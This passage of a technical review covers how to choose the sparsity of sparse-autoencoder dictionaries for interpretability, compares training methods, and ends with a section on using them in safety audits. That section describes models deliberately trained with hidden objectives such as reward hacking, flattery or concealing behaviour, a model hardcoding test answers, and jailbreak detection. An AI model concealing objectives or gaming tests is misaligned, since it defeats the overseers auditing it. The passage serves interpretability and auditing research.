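In their summary, Korznikov and colleagues say that the baselines match trained dictionaries, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability and 0.69 against 0.72 on probing with one latent. However, the 0.87 comes from the baseline whose decoder stayed near its random start, and the 0.69 comes from the one with a fixed random decoder. No single baseline did well on everything. The fixed random decoder, for example, lost more than a quarter of the explained variance.

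Their own statistics also show a larger gap than "match" suggests. Across two models, three layers and two training methods, the fully trained dictionaries were significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing with one latent in 21 of 30, and on RAVEL in 20 of 30. With three seeds per dictionary, a nonsignificant result doesn't show that two dictionaries are equal. The 0.03 gap in probing is smaller than the 0.035 that Chanin found necessary to compare single runs reliably, so the test may be too noisy to show a difference.

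Another result from the audit helps to explain why a random decoder makes so little difference. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a trained Gemma Scope dictionary, so that every latent fired as before but added some other latent's direction. Probing and interpretability scores barely changed, because these tests depend only on when latents fire, but the RAVEL score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. Probing therefore doesn't test whether the decoder is random, though it does detect a random encoder. With five latents, Korznikov and colleagues found a gap of 0.12 when the encoder was random, and Chanin found one of 0.11 with a completely random dictionary on a smaller set of tasks.

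Still, the random encoder scored 0.73 with five latents, well above the 0.50 expected from guessing, and about 30% of its latents had interpretability scores above 0.7. A latent that fires only at the extreme end of a random direction tends to select similar activations, which often come from texts with similar meanings. With tens of thousands of latents, some will also correlate with almost any concept by chance.

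The dictionary whose decoder stayed near its random start is harder to interpret. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that in a space of 2,304 dimensions, the chance that any of its latents could reach a cosine similarity of 1 with a given feature is below one in 10³⁰⁰. They conclude that it must score well by combining nearly random directions. But a similarity of 0.8 with the starting direction leaves more freedom than it seems. Write the starting direction as r and a feature perpendicular to it as f, both of length 1. The latent can then move to

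d = 0.8r + 0.6f

which has length 1 and a similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Random directions in this space rarely have a similarity above 0.1, so the latent could have learned a great deal about the feature. With a stricter limit of 0.95, the greatest possible similarity with f falls to 0.31. The RAVEL score then dropped only from 0.73 to 0.68, and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. The objection therefore weakens the argument but doesn't remove it.

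In an earlier control experiment, Karvonen and colleagues trained dictionaries on Pythia-1B and on a copy of it with random weights, which has learned nothing. The dictionaries for the real model did much better than those for the copy on sparse probing, but only slightly better on automated interpretability. Sparse probing can therefore show that a dictionary reflects something the model learned, while an automated interpretability score is weak evidence of this.

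Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general. A score from a sweep means little without a baseline at the same L0. At an L0 of 320, the dictionary kept near its random start reached a RAVEL score of 0.78, slightly higher than the fully trained dictionary's. High RAVEL scores at a high L0 are therefore poor evidence that the latents match real features. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines on the same data as the candidate, with several seeds, and looking at the gap on each test separately. Training baselines only for the two or three leading sparsity levels would reduce the compute needed.

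### Reconciling 50 to 150 with 200

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that probing worked best near an L0 of 200 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. For the same layer, Karvonen and colleagues chose an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise between several tests, so the two findings conflict less than they appear to.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also probed on more than 100 tasks, which should give more stable averages than the 35 in SAEBench. But their classifiers for this layer used 16 latents, while the main SAEBench results use one, and using several latents can make up for feature splitting. Since probing scores also hardly fall when latents fire too often, the best L0 for reading latents one at a time is probably somewhat lower than the best L0 for probing.

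For a middle layer of a model like Gemma 2 2B, 50 to 200 is a sensible starting range. Values below 50 have little support apart from interpretability scores, which barely fall when parts of the dictionary are random. If the latents' directions overlap much more at one value than at the next higher one, that is another reason to move up. Values above 200 make sense mainly when faithful reconstruction matters more than reading the latents. For a different model or layer, this range is only a starting guess.

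### A worked choice for three purposes

The following results are invented, but they follow the general shape of the published trends. Each score is an average over three seeds, and probing uses one latent and the 113 tasks.

| L0 | Automated interpretability | Probing | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.860 | 0.741 | 0.35 |
| 40 | 0.858 | 0.752 | 0.24 |
| 80 | 0.850 | 0.760 | 0.16 |
| 160 | 0.838 | 0.763 | 0.10 |
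| 320 | 0.810 | 0.762 | 0.06 |
| 640 | 0.765 | 0.751 | 0.04 |

As a rough guide, differences below 0.016 in interpretability and 0.004 in probing count as noise. These thresholds are for single runs. Averaging reduces the noise from testing, but differences between training seeds add some back. With real data, the spread between the three seeds would give a better threshold.

Someone browsing for ideas wants latents they can understand quickly, and can check anything interesting later. Interpretability is highest at an L0 of 20. Dictionaries at 40 and 80 are within 0.016 of that score, so the three are effectively tied, while 160 scores further below it. Of the three, 80 is the best choice because it has less than half the added loss of 20. The user should first compare a few dozen random latents from the dictionaries at 80 and 160, reading texts that activate them weakly as well as strongly.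 If the two sets seem equally clear, 160 is better.

For detecting a known concept, the probing scores at 80, 160 and 320 are too close to separate. An average over 113 tasks also says little about any particular concept, so the next step is to test the three dictionaries on labelled examples of the concept itself. Suppose the best latent for legal advice gives these results:

| L0 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
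|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90% | 70% | 0.79 |
| 160 | 86% | 82% | 0.84 |
| 320 | 64% | 85% | 0.73 |

An L0 of 160 is the best choice here, unless missed cases are much worse than false alarms. The user should also train a linear probe on the raw activations with the same examples. If the probe is more accurate, as the results of Kantamneni and colleagues suggest it will be, the user should use it for detection. The dictionary can still help show which related concepts the probe responds to.

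If the reconstruction will be substituted into the model, the sparsity level should be chosen by the added loss. For an experiment that can tolerate an added loss of 0.07, which lowers the probability of the correct token by about 7% on average, the lowest acceptable L0 is 320. If nobody needs to read the active latents, 640 is better. If someone does, 320 per token may be too many, and it is worth first trying a wider dictionary trained at an L0 of 160. One seed per value will probably be enough, because the added loss differs greatly between neighbouring values and the measurement is fairly stable. The time saved is better spent measuring the loss on the kind of text the experiment will use.

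## Training methods that improve the trade-off

A sweep compares dictionaries trained in the same way, so it finds the best compromise that one training method allows. A better method could lower the added loss or produce more reliable latents at the same L0. A method could also raise a benchmark score without doing either.

### Removing shrinkage

The first large improvement came from fixing shrinkage, the tendency of the L1 penalty to make active latents too weak. In 2024, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, pointed out that the encoder does two jobs. It decides which latents fire, and it estimates how strongly they fire. The penalty is useful for the first job but distorts the second, so their Gated SAE separates the two:

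a = 1[g > 0]·ReLU(m)

Here g and m each hold one number per latent, computed from the activation x. The first factor is 1 where g is positive and 0 elsewhere, so g decides whether a latent fires. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so m gives the strength. The training loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ ReLU(g) + ‖x − x̂_g‖²

The L1 penalty now applies only to g. In the last term, x̂_g is a second reconstruction that uses the positive values of g as strengths. Without this term, g would receive no useful signal about reconstruction, because the on-off step has zero slope. In practice, g and m use the same directions and differ only in scale and offset, which makes the encoder equivalent to JumpReLU.

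On models of up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as L1 dictionaries to reach comparable fidelity. The L1 dictionaries had 50% more latents, to make up for the extra compute that Gated training needs. The Gated latents were also no harder to read. Raters scored 342 latents as uninterpretable (0), maybe interpretable (1) or interpretable (2), mostly without knowing which method had produced them. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26.

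To check that TopK avoids shrinkage, Gao and colleagues kept each dictionary's choice of active latents and recalculated their strengths to give the best reconstruction. The strengths rose on average in L1 dictionaries but not in TopK ones. Correcting them closed only part of the gap between the two methods, so the L1 penalty must also have led to worse directions or a worse choice of latents. TopK latents were also easier to describe. At a similar L0, their n-gram descriptions had more than 1.5 times the recall of those for L1 latents and at least 0.9 times the precision.

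One advantage of the L1 penalty is that retraining gives similar results. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* compares the 50 most important latents in dictionaries trained from different seeds. With an L1 penalty, 95% to 100% of these latents recurred across seeds in every model tested. In models where one direction dominates the variance, the most important TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU latents recurred 7 to 53 percentage points less often than the rest of the dictionary. The two Gemma models did not have this problem.

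A small penalty on the strengths can restore the lost stability. In a Gated dictionary for GPT-2, it raised the share of recurring features from 11% to 98%. Unexplained variance fell from 15.7% to 14.6%, though L0 rose from 56.8 to 59.9.

### Letting L0 vary between tokens

TopK uses the same number of latents at every token, which Gao and colleagues called "likely suboptimal". Suppose the token "Canada" has features with strengths 6, 3 and 2, and the next token has features with strengths 1.5 and 0.5, all perpendicular. With k = 2, TopK drops the feature with strength 2, for a total squared error of 4. BatchTopK has the same average L0 of 2, but it keeps the four largest strengths across both tokens (6, 3, 2 and 1.5) and drops only the 0.5, for an error of 0.25.

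The gain in a real model can be much smaller. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, trained both kinds of dictionary on Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100. To compare how well the reconstructions preserved the model's behaviour, they took the KL divergence caused by zeroing the activation and measured what share of it each reconstruction avoided. On layer 12, the share was about 96% for both methods.

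BatchTopK had less absorption, at 0.20 compared with 0.27 on layer 12 and 0.11 compared with 0.13 on layer 20. A flexible limit may allow a general latent and a specific one to activate together on tokens where both apply. However, these rates come from single training runs, and absorption varied noticeably between seeds when Jin and colleagues repeated the BatchTopK runs.

### Training for several values of L0 at once

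Someone might want 30 active latents for reading and 120 for substituting the reconstruction into the model. An ordinary TopK dictionary can't do both well, because its reconstructions get worse when it uses many more latents than it did in training. Multi-TopK, from Gao and colleagues, adds a second reconstruction error to the loss:

loss = L(k) + L(4k)/8

With k = 32, training minimizes the squared error from the 32 strongest latents plus one eighth of the error from the 128 strongest. This was enough to make reconstruction improve steadily as more latents were switched on, though it slightly increased the error at k = 32.

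Balagansky and colleagues went further with HierarchicalTopK, which averages the error over every number of latents up to a maximum K:

loss = (1/K)·Σ ‖x − x̂_j‖², for j from 1 to K

Here x̂_j is the reconstruction from the j strongest latents. Computing all these errors adds little work, because each reconstruction is the previous one plus one more latent. A training step took about 1% longer than a TopK step in the same optimised code.

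A single dictionary trained this way with K = 128 explained at least as much variance as dictionaries trained separately for L0 values of 32, 64 and 128. Its automated interpretability score barely changed between L0 values of 32 and 128, so a user could get the better reconstruction at 128 without the usual drop in readability.

But the loss may encourage absorption. In the original "Canada" example, the three general latents leave errors of 13, 4 and 0 as they are added one by one, for an average of 5.7. The single "Canada" latent leaves no error at any step. The HierarchicalTopK loss is therefore lower for the combined latent, even when the dictionary has room for all three general ones. HierarchicalTopK latents fired less often than those of an ordinary dictionary, which is consistent with more specialised latents. Balagansky and colleagues did not measure absorption or added loss, so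 the method's advantage has so far been shown only in explained variance and description scores.

### Matryoshka dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE also sums several reconstruction errors, but it divides the latents by their position in the dictionary instead of their strength. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, used 65,536 latents and five nested groups, consisting of the first 2,048 latents, the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and all of them. Each group has to reconstruct the activation without the latents outside it:

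loss = Σ ‖x − x̂_m‖², summed over the five group sizes m

The earlier example helps explain why this discourages absorption. The activation on "short" is s + h, where s represents "starts with S" and h represents the word itself. Suppose the S latent is in the inner group and the "short" latent is outside it.

| Dictionary | Active latents on "short" | Error with all latents | Error with the inner group |
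|---|---|---|---|
| honest | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| absorbing | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Ordinary training counts only the middle two columns, so it favors the absorbing dictionary. Matryoshka training also counts the last column. When the S latent does not fire on "short", no other latent in the inner group can replace it, so the inner group's error doubles.

On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka dictionary and 0.49 for a BatchTopK dictionary. The Matryoshka dictionary needed one latent on average to detect a first letter, while the BatchTopK dictionary needed three. The two dictionaries had similar automated interpretability scores.

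Reconstruction was slightly worse, with 70% of the variance explained compared with 72%, and training took about 50% longer. Added loss was comparable to that of other methods at higher L0 values. For someone who needs general concepts, this looks like an improvement in the latents with little reduction in faithfulness.

How much Matryoshka training worsens added loss depends on how heavily it weights the inner groups. When Bussmann and colleagues reduced that weight, added loss improved to about the BatchTopK level, but absorption increased. Using ten groups instead of five slightly reduced absorption but made loss recovered and interpretability considerably worse. Matryoshka training therefore adds a second trade-off, between absorption and reconstruction, which users have to balance in addition to choosing L0.

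It may also replace some absorption with hedging, because the inner group is a narrow dictionary. Suppose h is present on a fraction q of S words, and the S latent adds s + ch. On the other S words, the unwanted ch causes an error of c² in both the inner and the full reconstruction. On "short", the inner error is (1 − c)², while the outer latent can correct the full reconstruction. The total is

2(1 − q)c² + q(1 − c)²

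which is smallest at c = q/(2 − q). With q = 0.2, the S latent contains 0.11 of h. The inner group alone would favour 0.20, so the full reconstruction reduces the hedging without eliminating it. In a toy dataset with nested features, Bussmann and colleagues found that Matryoshka latents closely matched the true directions but still had small overlaps with related features.

At a high L0, there is less absorption to remove. On a small model trained only on chess games, Matryoshka dictionaries matched other methods up to an L0 of about 150, then did slightly worse at representing the board position. That model's activations have only 512 dimensions, so an L0 of 150 is much less sparse there than in Gemma 2 2B. The result is therefore weak evidence about larger models.

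Martin-Linares and Ling tried to make Matryoshka latents more consistent between runs. After each of seven rounds of training, they kept the latents with the largest estimated effect on the model's next-token loss, froze their encoder directions and retrained everything else. The last two rounds had 197 of these latents in common. New dictionaries built around them had less absorption and better RAVEL scores, but their automated interpretability scores dropped sharply at the lowest L0 values. In the main experiment, the 197 latents were exempt from the limit on active latents, which complicates comparisons by L0. A version that counted them toward the limit showed similar trends.

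### Training on the model's predictions

Since squared error is an imperfect guide to how well the model's predictions survive, end-to-end training minimises the KL divergence from the original predictions instead. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, compared three dictionaries for layer 6 of GPT-2 small, all with an L1 penalty:

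| What the dictionary learns to match | L0 | Latents in use | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| activations at layer 6 | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| final predictions | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| final predictions and activations at later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

A dictionary trained on predictions needed 60% fewer active latents than an ordinary dictionary to reach the same added loss. At a fixed L0 between 50 and 300, training on predictions cut the added loss by more than half. Doubling the ordinary dictionary's training data did not noticeably narrow the gap.

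However, a reconstruction can lead to the right prediction through a different computation from the original model's. The dictionary in the second row reconstructed the activations at every later layer much worse than the ordinary one did, which suggests that those layers were computing their answer differently. An explanation of the original model based on this dictionary's latents could therefore describe a computation that the model doesn't perform. To address this, the third dictionary's training loss also includes the average squared error at later layers. Its errors in the last layers were close to the ordinary dictionary's, and its latents were at least as interpretable by automated scores.

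End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, because every step runs the rest of the language model. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found that a dictionary needs this only briefly. Karvonen trained on squared error for 475 million tokens, then used a combined loss for the last 25 million:

loss = ½(‖x − x̂‖² + α·KL)

For each batch, the KL term is multiplied by α, the squared error divided by the KL divergence, so both terms contribute equally. This short fine-tune cut the added loss by 20% to 50%. In the invented sweep from the previous section, doubling L0 from 80 to 160 cut the added loss by 38%, so a short fine-tune could reduce it about as much as doubling L0.

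On Gemma 2 2B, the fine-tune matched or beat full end-to-end training at L0 values of 40, 80 and 160, and took about half the time. It did worse at an L0 of 20, where training had not fully converged. At an L0 of 160, even training on squared error alone did as well as full end-to-end training. Much of the advantage that Braun and colleagues found for end-to-end training may therefore disappear with TopK and a moderate L0.

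Most of the error that fine-tuning removes seems to have a simple cause, since an update to the dictionary's weights restricted to rank 2 achieved more than half of the improvement. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the reverse approach of adapting the language model to a fixed dictionary through small trainable changes. Karvonen found that fine-tuning the dictionary worked slightly better. Fine-tuning the dictionary also leaves the model under study unchanged.

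Dictionaries trained end to end for the whole run did notably worse on two tests of their latents, absorption and RAVEL, than dictionaries trained on squared error that reached a similar loss. Karvonen suspected that the order of the training data was the cause, since end-to-end training can't shuffle tokens from different texts. But in a fine-tuning test, using batches 16 times as large hardly changed the scores.

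The short fine-tune improved probing and RAVEL results for L1 dictionaries, but its effects on TopK dictionaries were small and inconsistent. It is a sensible last step for a dictionary whose reconstructions will replace the model's activations, though there is little evidence that it makes latents easier to read.

### Transcoders

A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input x, so its loss is

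loss = ‖MLP(x) − (Da + b)‖² + sparsity penalty

where the strengths a come from x. With an SAE on the MLP's output, the latents describe a result that the original MLP still has to compute. A transcoder's latents take over the computation, so a reader can follow what each one responds to and what it contributes. If an earlier latent adds direction d to the residual stream and a later one reads direction e, the direct effect of the first on the second is the earlier latent's strength times e·d. This makes transcoders useful for tracing circuits.

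Comparing transcoders with SAEs at the same L0 is also unfair, because predicting an output from an input is harder than copying the output. Paulo and Belrose's transcoder degraded Pythia-160M less than their SAE did, but it replaced only one MLP's output, while the SAE replaced the whole residual stream. Transcoders still face a conflict between sparsity and faithfulness, and the replacement models of Ameisen and colleagues contain errors as a result. Karvonen expects fine-tuning on predictions to help such models, but did not test this on circuits.

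### Penalties and masking against absorption

Two methods from 2026 try to reduce absorption without Matryoshka's nested groups or in addition to them. Jin and colleagues add a penalty, called C²R, on pairs of latents with similar directions. For each latent i, they find the latent j whose direction is most similar and add

ρ²·(‖z_i‖ + ‖z_j‖)

to the loss, averaged over all latents. Here ρ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, or zero if it is negative, and z_i lists the strengths of latent i across a whole batch of tokens. The norm ‖z_i‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares.

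Suppose a batch has 100 words that start with S, four of which are "short", and that s and h both have strength 1. Directions have length 1, so the absorbing latent fires at √2 to add s + h.

| Dictionary | Active latents, total | L1 penalty | ‖z_i‖ + ‖z_j‖ | ρ² | C²R penalty for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| honest | 104 | 104 | 10 + 2 = 12 | 0 | 0 |
| absorbing | 100 | 101.7 | 9.8 + 2.8 = 12.6 | 0.5 | 6.3 |

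Unlike the ordinary measures of sparsity, the new penalty discourages absorption in two ways. Spreading one feature's activity over two latents increases the sum of the norms, and the direction they share makes ρ positive. The factor ρ² keeps unrelated latents from being merged, but the penalty could still push apart two real features that happen to have similar directions.

When Jin and colleagues removed the ρ² factor from C²R, automated interpretability rose from 0.92 to 0.99 and absorption fell slightly, but the KL divergence was about four times as large. Someone who checked only interpretability and absorption would have chosen the dictionary that damaged the model's behaviour by far the most.

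Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, changed the training text instead. They replaced each token with "..." with a probability of 0.3, ran the language model on the result and trained the dictionary on those activations. They hoped that disrupting the text would stop the dictionary from relying on features that usually occur together. They applied it to Matryoshka dictionaries with 4,096 latents. The table shows the absorption rate implied by their scores, which they report as 100% minus the rate:

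| L0 | Pythia-160M, ordinary text | Pythia-160M, masked text | Gemma 2 2B, ordinary text | Gemma 2 2B, masked text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 11.5% | 9.2% | 5.4% |
| 40 | 8.4% | 6.6% | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| 80 | 5.4% | 3.6% | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 160 | 2.6% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 1.0% |

Masking helped most at an L0 of 20. On Gemma, it made absorption slightly worse at 80 and 160, where the Matryoshka dictionary already had almost no absorption. Explained variance rose or fell by about one percentage point or less. At an L0 of 20, masking also improved classifiers trained on the latents by 1.5 points for Pythia and 2.4 for Gemma on eight datasets that differed from their training data. Classifiers trained on the raw activations still did better.

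It isn't clear why masking reduces this kind of absorption. The test uses first letters, and masking "short" removes both the word and its S, so the two features still always occur together. Narayanaswamy and colleagues argue that masking works by changing the context of the remaining tokens. They report one result per setting, so some of the smaller differences may be random variation between seeds. They also did not test readability or added loss, and a dictionary trained on masked text might reconstruct ordinary text less faithfully.

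### Improvements in readability, behaviour and absorption together

The best evidence on all three comes from Jin and colleagues, who trained four kinds of dictionary on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using five seeds for each and an L0 of 100. OrtSAE, an earlier method, penalises similar directions regardless of how strongly the latents fire. The second column gives the KL divergence as a share of the divergence caused by zeroing the activation, so lower is better.

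| Method | KL divergence | Automated interpretability | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 3.79% | 0.931 | 0.191 |
| Matryoshka | 4.03% | 0.931 | 0.036 |
| OrtSAE | 3.85% | 0.930 | 0.082 |
| C²R | 3.72% | 0.931 | 0.066 |

C²R cut absorption by about two thirds, and Matryoshka by about four fifths, with no measurable change in readability. Jin and colleagues write that C²R had the lowest absorption, but in their figures Matryoshka's is lower. Matryoshka's KL divergence was about 6% higher than BatchTopK's, a small difference but larger than the variation between seeds. C²R's KL divergence was slightly lower than BatchTopK's, but the difference is too small to be certain.

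Single runs on larger models gave broadly similar results. On Llama 3 8B, absorption fell from 0.147 to 0.041 with C²R and 0.035 with Matryoshka, and KL divergence hardly changed. On Qwen3-8B, C²R had the lowest absorption, but its KL divergence was 14% higher than BatchTopK's. BatchTopK's absorption on that model was already below 0.01, so the penalty had little absorption to reduce.

None of these methods clearly improves all three properties. They greatly reduce absorption with little or no loss in the other two, but the absorption test covers only spelling. A Matryoshka or C²R dictionary is a better starting point for finding general concepts than plain BatchTopK at the same L0. For replacing activations, the short fine-tune has the strongest evidence of improving faithfulness. Karvonen applied it only to L1 and TopK dictionaries, so absorption would need to be measured again after fine-tuning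 a Matryoshka or C²R dictionary.

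## Using a dictionary in a safety audit

A safety auditor looks for hidden or unintended behaviour in a language model, such as deceiving users or sabotaging code. The auditor can read the latents that fire in a suspicious transcript, or use a single latent to flag transcripts in a large collection. The best L0 depends on which of these the auditor is doing and what they hope to conclude.

### What an audit needs from a latent

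An auditor who relies on a latent to detect a behaviour needs five things to be true, and L0 affects all of them:

| Requirement | Effect of L0 |
|---|---|
| The concept has a latent | Too low an L0 can merge the concept with others |
| The latent fires in all relevant cases | Absorption usually falls as L0 rises, but the latent may also fire in more irrelevant cases |
| The latent's label holds on new text | Labels get worse at many hundreds, with no clear difference between about 30 and 150 |
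| The reconstruction preserves the behaviour | A higher L0 helps |
| A second training run finds the same latent | A lower L0 helps in TopK dictionaries |

How sparsity affects labels depends partly on how researchers average the interpretability scores. In a research update from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2025) weighted each latent's score by how often the latent fires, so that the average reflects the latents a reader is likely to see. This average fell as L0 rose for nearly all their dictionaries. The exception was a JumpReLU version with an extra penalty on latents that fire on more than about a tenth of tokens. Someone who reads whole transcripts latent by latent therefore has more reason to prefer a low L0 than someone who uses a single well-tested latent.

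A public dictionary can also lack a latent for reasons unrelated to L0. Goodfire, a company that trains SAEs, removes latents for harmful content before releasing its dictionaries. It removed about 3.5% of the latents from its dictionaries for Llama 3.3 70B and 30% from those for Llama 3.1 8B, although these figures include latents that never fired. Most of the harmful latents concerned graphic descriptions of crime, which an auditor might well be looking for.

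### Finding a problem and ruling one out

A dictionary can help an auditor find a problem even if it fails most of these requirements. If one latent fires on a few deceptive transcripts, the auditor can read them and then test the model directly. It doesn't matter much that the latent missed other cases. But an auditor who wants to show that a model never deceives users has to know how many cases the latent misses, and which ones.

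Suppose an auditor has a million transcripts, of which 100 show the behaviour. The chosen latent has a recall of 95% and fires on 0.1% of the other transcripts:

| Transcripts | Latent fires | Latent silent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with the behaviour | 95 | 5 |
| 999,900 without it | about 1,000 | about 998,900 |

Only about 9% of the latent's 1,095 alarms are real. But one person could read all the flagged transcripts in about 55 hours, at three minutes each, so the latent is very useful for finding cases. The five cases it missed remain among almost a million unflagged transcripts.

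A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per transcript is also hard to achieve. In a dictionary with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100, the average latent fires on one token in 655. If its firings were independent, it would fire at least once in 78% of 1,000-token transcripts, or in 53% at an L0 of 50. Real firings cluster, so the true percentages would be lower. Even so, the auditor will usually have to ignore weak activations, which lowers recall somewhat.

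Absorption makes the misses systematic. Suppose the latent represents deception, and all five missed transcripts involve forged invoices, which have their own latent that has absorbed the deception direction. If each transcript had an independent 5% chance of being missed, the chance of missing all five would be about one in three million. With absorption, the deception latent misses all five every time, and it will miss forged invoices in new transcripts too. If the model later forges more invoices and deceives users less in other ways, the latent's recall will fall from 95% towards zero.

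This matters for what an auditor can conclude from finding nothing. If the auditor reads every alarm among N transcripts and none is real, the 95% upper limit on the rate of the behaviour is about

3 / (N × recall)

With a million transcripts and a recall of 95%, the upper limit is 3.2 cases per million. For forged invoices the recall is zero, so the audit can't set a limit. Showing with 95% confidence that recall is at least 95% takes 59 independent examples, all of them caught. An auditor who worries about absorption would need that many for each subtype.

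### Audits of models with planted behaviours

One way to test auditing tools is to plant a behaviour in a model and see whether auditors can find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have an objective and conceal it. The objective was reward hacking, exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's behaviour. Three of the four teams that investigated the model detected the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*.

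SAE-based methods at first seemed to be the strongest approach to this game. Marks later pointed out that searching the training data by meaning also worked well, so the result is weaker evidence for dictionaries than it first appeared. Neither account gives the dictionary's L0.

AuditBench extends the idea to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, questioned each version and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent different tools and ran it 16 times on each model with each tool.

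With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which generated many varied texts for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. A tool based on SAE latents helped little on any type of model.

The SAE tool used Goodfire's dictionary for layer 50. Sheshadri and colleagues don't give its L0, but Goodfire lists an L0 of 121 for this model's layer 50 dictionary. The tool kept only the 50 strongest latents at each token, so it typically discarded more than half of those active. A language model then removed latents about low-level syntax, as well as tokens whose latents had no common theme. The agent therefore read far fewer latents than were active, and a higher L0 would not have given it more to read.

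The tool made a large difference in one case, a model that argued against AI regulation. The agent identified this model in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, and in 8 of 16 when it used latents about AI governance and criticism of government to guide its questions. But it succeeded in 15 runs with each of two tools that generated varied prompts, and in 14 with a tool that described activations in words.

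The agent sometimes failed even when the tool reported the right latent. One model cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the answers to test cases. The tool reported a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent still asked only generic questions about puzzles and code. Changing L0 would not fix this, though a more capable agent might use the same latent better.

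The tool also read activations on only 50 fixed prompts, so it could easily miss a behaviour that depends on context. No tool that used the model's activations, including this one, helped to find a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. On the models trained most effectively not to confess, tools of this kind lowered the agent's success rate by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points on average.

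Anthropic also uses dictionaries to investigate its own models. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes SAE features as one of several practical tools in its alignment assessment. For Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the network, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary. The SAE's latents included "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", and Anthropic used gradients to estimate which latents influenced the model's behaviour. The summary's description of the dictionary doesn't include its L0.

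These investigations are good examples of using latents as leads. They can't show how much the latents miss, because nobody has a complete list of what a real model does wrong.

### DeepMind's results on harmful intent

Smith and colleagues tested whether latents could detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, and some harmless requests looked harmful. The main test used jailbreaks and datasets that were not in the training examples. The researchers expected a classifier that used only a few latents to do well on this test because it would have fewer chances to rely on irrelevant details.

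The update reports AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one. A linear probe on the raw activations scored 1.0 on familiar data and above 0.999 on the new jailbreaks and datasets. The best single latents did worse. Classifiers with five or more latents were nearly perfect on familiar data but generalised less well than the probe. Training the dictionaries further on chat conversations improved the results but didn't close the gap with the probe. L0 appears only on the axes of the plots, so the update doesn't single out a value for this task.

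Auditors should test dictionaries on unfamiliar cases. Smith and colleagues also trained a probe on the SAE's reconstructions. On familiar test data, this probe scored only 0.0018 lower than the probe trained on raw activations, but on the new data it scored 0.048 lower. The information missing from the reconstructions therefore mattered much more in situations the training examples didn't cover.

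It isn't clear why the latents did worse. The model may represent harmful intent as many related concepts, which a probe can combine but a single latent can't. The dictionary may also have failed to learn a concept that the model has. Smith and colleagues concluded that they should put less effort into improving SAEs, citing this result and other researchers' failures at probing, unlearning and steering.

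Marks disagreed with part of this conclusion, arguing that even a perfect dictionary might not produce classifiers that generalise better, so the experiment tests a claim about sparse classifiers more than a claim about SAEs. A fairer test would let a person choose which latents a classifier may use. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the size of the gap still counted against SAEs, because it suggested that the dictionaries had not found the right concepts. For an auditor who only needs a detector, the practical result is still that the probe worked better.

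### A certificate for the reconstruction

Added loss measured on a sample may not hold on other text. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, derived a statistical guarantee that accounts for this. Their method collects the latents that fire on one set of text into a pool, then runs the language model on separate text using reconstructions built only from that pool. With 95% confidence,

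original model's average loss on new text ≤ L + G + Δη + margin

Here L is the measured loss with the restricted reconstruction. G is the average absolute difference in loss between the original model and the model with the unrestricted reconstruction. η is the share of texts that need a latent from outside the pool, and Δ is the largest possible difference in loss. The margin allows for sampling error and shrinks with the square root of the number of texts.

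For layer 30 of Llama 3 8B, with 64 active latents and 10,000 texts, the sum is

6.206 + 0.915 + 0.049 + 0.748 = 7.918 bits

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count a certificate as informative if it is below the loss from guessing every token with equal probability, which is 16.97 bits for this model.

This test sets a very low bar. A dictionary for layer 20 also passed, given enough text, although with its reconstructions the model's most likely next token stayed the same only 36% of the time and accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell from 63% to 44%. At layer 30, accuracy fell only to 58%. The four dictionaries tested between layers 4 and 16 could not pass with any amount of text.

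The guarantee also needs several assumptions:

- The test texts are independent samples from the same distribution as the text it will apply to. The experiments used 32-token pieces of web text, which are very different from long conversations with an agent.
- The model, dictionary and pool stay fixed before the test begins.
- The loss has an upper limit. To ensure this, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal averaged the model's predictions equally with a uniform guess.

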